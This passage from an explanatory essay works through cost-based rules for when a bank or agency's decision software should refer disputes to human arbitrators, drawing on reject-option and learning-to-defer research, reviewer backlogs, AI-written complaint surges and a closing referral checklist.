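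A wrong ruling in a test case also harms all 500 people at once, which justifies spending more on it. Three arbitrators who each erred independently 12% of the time would reach a wrong majority decision about 4% of the time. The two additional arbitrators would cost 240 and reduce the expected loss by about another 2,400. Real arbitrators are not fully independent, so the true gain would be smaller, but even a much smaller gain could cover the cost.

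### The reject option and learning to defer

Engineers faced a similar choice when they built machines to read printed characters. A machine could reject an ambiguous character instead of classifying it. Chow (1957) assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings to find the best system. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), gave an optimum rule for rejection and described how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

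Under Chow's rule, if the penalty is 1 for an error and $c$ for a rejection, the machine should decide only when its chance of being right exceeds $1 - c$. In an example from *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020), $c$ is 0.2, so the machine's chance of being right must exceed 80%. The referral formula reduces to this rule if the human never errs, with $c$ equal to the extra cost of the human divided by the loss.

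| Loss if the result is wrong | $c$, with an extra cost of 119 | Confidence the software needs |
|---|---|---|
| 595 | 0.20 | 80% |
| 1,190 | 0.10 | 90% |
| 5,950 | 0.02 | 98% |

For a loss of 60, $c$ is greater than 1, so the software always decides. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost that varies from case to case, which is the version an operator needs. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) warns that Chow's rule is not appropriate when the confidence scores are estimated from data, as a bank's always are.

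The reject option treats the human as equally reliable in every case. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, dropped that assumption and called the result learning to defer. In their example, a model has low confidence on an unusual form of melanoma, but the doctor who would take over is even worse at spotting it, so the model should decide. The same reasoning applies if the human is biased against some group. They ran their experiments on real data with simulated decision makers because records of real ones were difficult to obtain.

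Mozannar and Sontag (2020) proved in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* that, if only errors matter, the system should defer whenever its chance of being right is no higher than the expert's. They also allow for a cost of asking the expert, and setting that cost to $(c_H - c_A)/L$ gives the referral formula. Their method trains the model and the deferral rule together, so the model can specialize in cases the expert handles badly.

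Later research covers cases with several experts. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) points out that the training methods based on this work lack a theoretical guarantee and can miss a perfect division of labour between the model and the experts, even when the model is capable of one.

A bank can also choose among several people. Suppose a clerk costs 15 per dispute and is wrong 17% of the time. For a loss of 720, the average total cost is 145 for software, 137.40 for the clerk and 206.40 for the arbitrator, so the loan applicant's dispute would go to the clerk. But the clerk's 17% is an average over all disputes, most of them about data. He has to apply the bank's definition of income just as the software does, so in the applicant's dispute he would be no more accurate than the software and would cost 14 more.

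### Reviewer capacity and delay

A fixed cost per referral is unrealistic when reviewers have a backlog. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) contrasts the classical model, in which the human answers immediately at a fixed cost, with platforms where a congested queue delays human reviews.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive a rule for when an automated system should refer a question to a human expert. In their setup, a language model gives an answer and a confidence level for each question, and the system either issues the answer or adds the question to the experts' queue. Each period a question waits in the queue carries a penalty. The best policy is to refer a question when confidence falls below a threshold that depends on the current backlog, because each referral also delays later ones. In a test on medical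 exam questions, taking the queue into account brought no benefit when experts cleared each question before the next arrived, but it helped a great deal once they fell behind. The model assumes that the experts are always right.

Waiting can easily cost as much as the arbitrator. The loan applicant loses about 1 a day by paying the higher rate elsewhere while she waits. Cases involving banks take about 52 days at South Africa's financial ombudsman, according to The Citizen's *AI is dumping 150-page complaints on finance ombud’s desk*. A wait that long would raise the extra cost of referral from 119 to 171 and the threshold to 2,137.50. The public services ombudsman for Wales takes 53 weeks on average to investigate a complaint, as Haines reports in *Watchdog ‘stretched to limit’ amid deluge of complaints*, and that wait would raise the threshold to 6,125.

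However, the applicant is the one who has to wait, and she may prefer to, so the bank should not use the delay as a reason to deny her a human ruling without asking her. A benefits agency can avoid much of the harm from delay by continuing payments until the ruling, but a bank can't easily lend money provisionally.

A long queue can also make reviewers less accurate. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) cites a radiologist who made a critical misdiagnosis after reading 162 cases in a day, more than three times the usual 50. The paper's system tracks how many cases the human has handled and refers fewer as fatigue sets in. The fatigue is simulated, and one simulated expert starts at 90% accuracy, improves to 100% while warming up, and then declines towards 70%. If the software is wrong 20% of the time, referring a case to that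 expert late in the day makes a wrong result more likely.

Referring fewer cases makes sense when arbitrators are overloaded for an afternoon, but over a year the bank can change how many it employs. In disputes with a loss of 3,000, a rested arbitrator prevents an expected loss of 240 per dispute, while an overloaded one prevents only 60, less than the 119 he costs. A bank that employed too few arbitrators could therefore use the formula to argue that human review was a waste of money. It should instead compare the cost of hiring more arbitrators with the losses they would prevent. For these disputes, the bank could justify paying up to 241 per ruling to keep the error rate at 12%.

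### Error rates without a known right answer

The formula needs a value for $e$, the error rate, which has to be measured against a right answer. A bank statement can provide that answer in a dispute about data, but in a dispute over norms the operator has to find a substitute.

One possible measure is the share of results that a higher body would reverse on appeal. This works reasonably well for disputes over the meaning of a statute, because a court has the authority to settle them, but badly for a bank's own 40% limit, which a court might never review. Appeals also take years, and the parties decide which cases to appeal.

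Error could also be defined as disagreement with a panel. Suppose that in a large pool of experienced arbitrators, 60% would count the disability allowance as income and 40% would not. Software that counts it disagrees with 40% of them, while two arbitrators drawn at random disagree with each other 48% of the time ($0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6$). Software that always adopted the majority view would therefore have a lower "error rate" than the average arbitrator whenever the pool was split, and the formula would never refer a dispute to a human.

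This is the wrong result, because a 60–40 split is a good reason to have someone with authority decide the question. Panel disagreement is more useful as a trigger for referral. An operator could show a few typical files to ten arbitrators each year and refer any question on which three or more dissent.

The software's confidence is a poor basis for deciding when to refer a dispute to a person. Saketos and colleagues measure confidence by generating several answers to the same question and counting how many agree. They note that agreement does not guarantee a correct answer. In a dispute over norms, agreement may only mean that the system applies the same disputed norm every time. A language model whose instructions contain the bank's policy could answer "only wages count" twenty times out of twenty. Software that simply divides 900 by 2,000 returns 45% with no sign of uncertainty. Even an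 argumentation program returns "undecided" only if somebody has entered both norms.

Systems that learn to defer have a related problem because they learn from the expert's answers or from labels that researchers treat as the truth. If the labels are past rulings by arbitrators who read "income" narrowly, the system will treat that reading as correct and will be unlikely to refer the next applicant who challenges it.

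### The value of being heard

People may want a human to consider their case even if the result would be the same. Adding a value $v$ for this changes the rule to

$$(e_A - e_H) \times L + v > c_H - c_A$$

If $v$ is 40, the threshold in the original example falls from 1,487.50 to 987.50. The hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues suggests that $v$ would not disappear as software improved, but it does not give a monetary value for $v$.

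In a test case, everyone benefits from a correct ruling, but only one person gets a hearing. The operator could invite the other 499 to send written arguments before the arbitrator rules. That would give them part of the value of a hearing, and one of them might raise a point that the first person missed.

### AI-written appeals in large numbers

TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer’* observes that the effort of complaining used to discourage spurious complaints. It also discouraged people with good complaints and little time. Chatbots have removed much of that effort. Media Drum World's *AI clog* (2026), which relays reporting by the Guardian, cites the head of a British association of council lawyers, who said that complaints to local authorities had grown from about two pages to around twenty. The longest she knew of ran to 200 pages.

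The UK's Financial Ombudsman Service says AI-written complaints often contain fake laws and rulings and increasingly cause delays (Lipson, *Bank complaint delays warning as AI 'makes up fake laws'*). The Citizen reports that in cases before the South African ombudsman, financial firms also use AI to write their replies, so an adjudicator may have to read long machine-written documents from both sides.

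The best figures are from American federal courts. Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, found that people without lawyers brought 16.8% of civil cases in the 2025 fiscal year, excluding those filed by prisoners, up from a long-run average of 11%. By 2025, the volume of filings and orders in the first 180 days of such cases was 158% higher than before capable chatbots. In a sample of complaints, the share containing AI-generated text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. Shah and Levy do not claim to have shown that AI caused the increase. In Britain, *Generative complaints* describes rising caseloads at a dozen complaints bodies but calls the evidence for AI's role circumstantial.

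Polished complaints do not seem to succeed more often. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) used features of the writing to flag complaints probably drafted with AI's help. Courts dismissed 61.1% of the flagged complaints and 53.6% of the others, and the flagged ones had no better win rate. The difference in dismissal rates may reflect who uses AI as much as what AI writes. It would also be a bad reason to ignore flagged complaints, since almost two-fifths of them were not dismissed and their filers were more often first-time litigants.

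Long complaints raise $c_H$ in the referral rule. If an arbitrator needs twice as long to read each file, the cost rises to 240 and the threshold to 2,987.50, so people with short, clear complaints lose access to a human because other people's are long. Operators could charge a fee, and National Law Review's *Managing AI Complaints* notes that court fees, which run from £35 to £10,000, can be an effective filter. TechRadar mentions word limits and templates, which are fairer to people who cannot afford a fee. A form could ask which rule the person objects to and what she wants the operator to do. An employment adviser quoted in Media Drum World says that many AI-written letters don't state what the writer wants done.

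The operator can then group the complaints by norm. If 2,000 letters object to the definition of income, a single test case can answer all of them. Software can do much of the sorting, with a clerk checking a sample for letters that contain a different argument. One letter with a serious argument is enough to put a norm in doubt, but the operator should not treat the number of letters as evidence, since one person with a chatbot can produce hundreds in an afternoon.

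### Who chooses the referrals

A bank that applies the formula to its own disputes also chooses the inputs. If it puts its software's error rate at 14% instead of 20%, the threshold rises from 1,487.50 to 5,950, and hardly anyone outside the bank could tell. The bank can also leave out the applicant's losses. A wrongly refused loan might cost the bank 200 in lost profit and the applicant 720. Somebody outside the lending department should set the error rates, and $L$ should include the losses on both sides.

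The choice of test case matters just as much. The bank would like to test its definition of income against an applicant who spends her whole allowance on care, then use the ruling against applicants who spend half. It can settle with the strongest applicants before a ruling, much as the department tried to do in Robodebt. Organisations that represent applicants have the opposite incentive. A simple remedy is for the arbitrator to hear one case nominated by each side, which costs another 120. Choosing a case at random is cheaper but may produce one that doesn't raise the question clearly.

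### A checklist for referral

The formula works only where error rates are meaningful, so an operator should apply it after the checks that do not depend on error rates. For each dispute, the operator should go through the following list and stop at the first check that applies.

1. Legal duty. If a law entitles the person to a human decision, refer the dispute whatever the formula gives. Where everyone who complains has this right, the remaining checks determine which disputes need an arbitrator with authority over the norm and which a clerk can handle.
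2. Unresolved norm. Refer the dispute if the two sides rely on different norms or readings, the difference affects the result, and no binding ruling settles it. An objection to the rule itself also counts. Group similar disputes, refer a test case and apply the ruling to all of them.
3. New kind of case. Refer the dispute if it contains a potentially important fact that no earlier ruling has dealt with, such as an allowance that the agency is reviewing. The operator has no basis yet for estimating how often its software gets such cases wrong.
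4. High loss. Apply the formula to what remains, using current figures for the backlog and for reviewers' accuracy.
5. Random sample. Refer a small share of the remaining disputes by lot.

The order of the checks matters for the loan applicant. Her loss of 720 is too small to send her to an arbitrator under the fourth check, but the second check sends her to one before anyone calculates the loss.

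The random sample provides evidence for correcting the fourth check. As Saketos and colleagues point out, when a system issues its own answer, nobody learns whether the answer was wrong, so an operator that becomes too optimistic about its software stops collecting the evidence that would correct its optimism. If 10,000 disputes remain after the first four checks, referring 200 of them at random would cost the bank an extra 23,800 and give it the same kind of estimate as an audit of insurance denials that nobody appealed. The arbitrators should also record any norm they think is open to question, because some people in the sample will have disputed a rule in a letter that the software classified as a data error.
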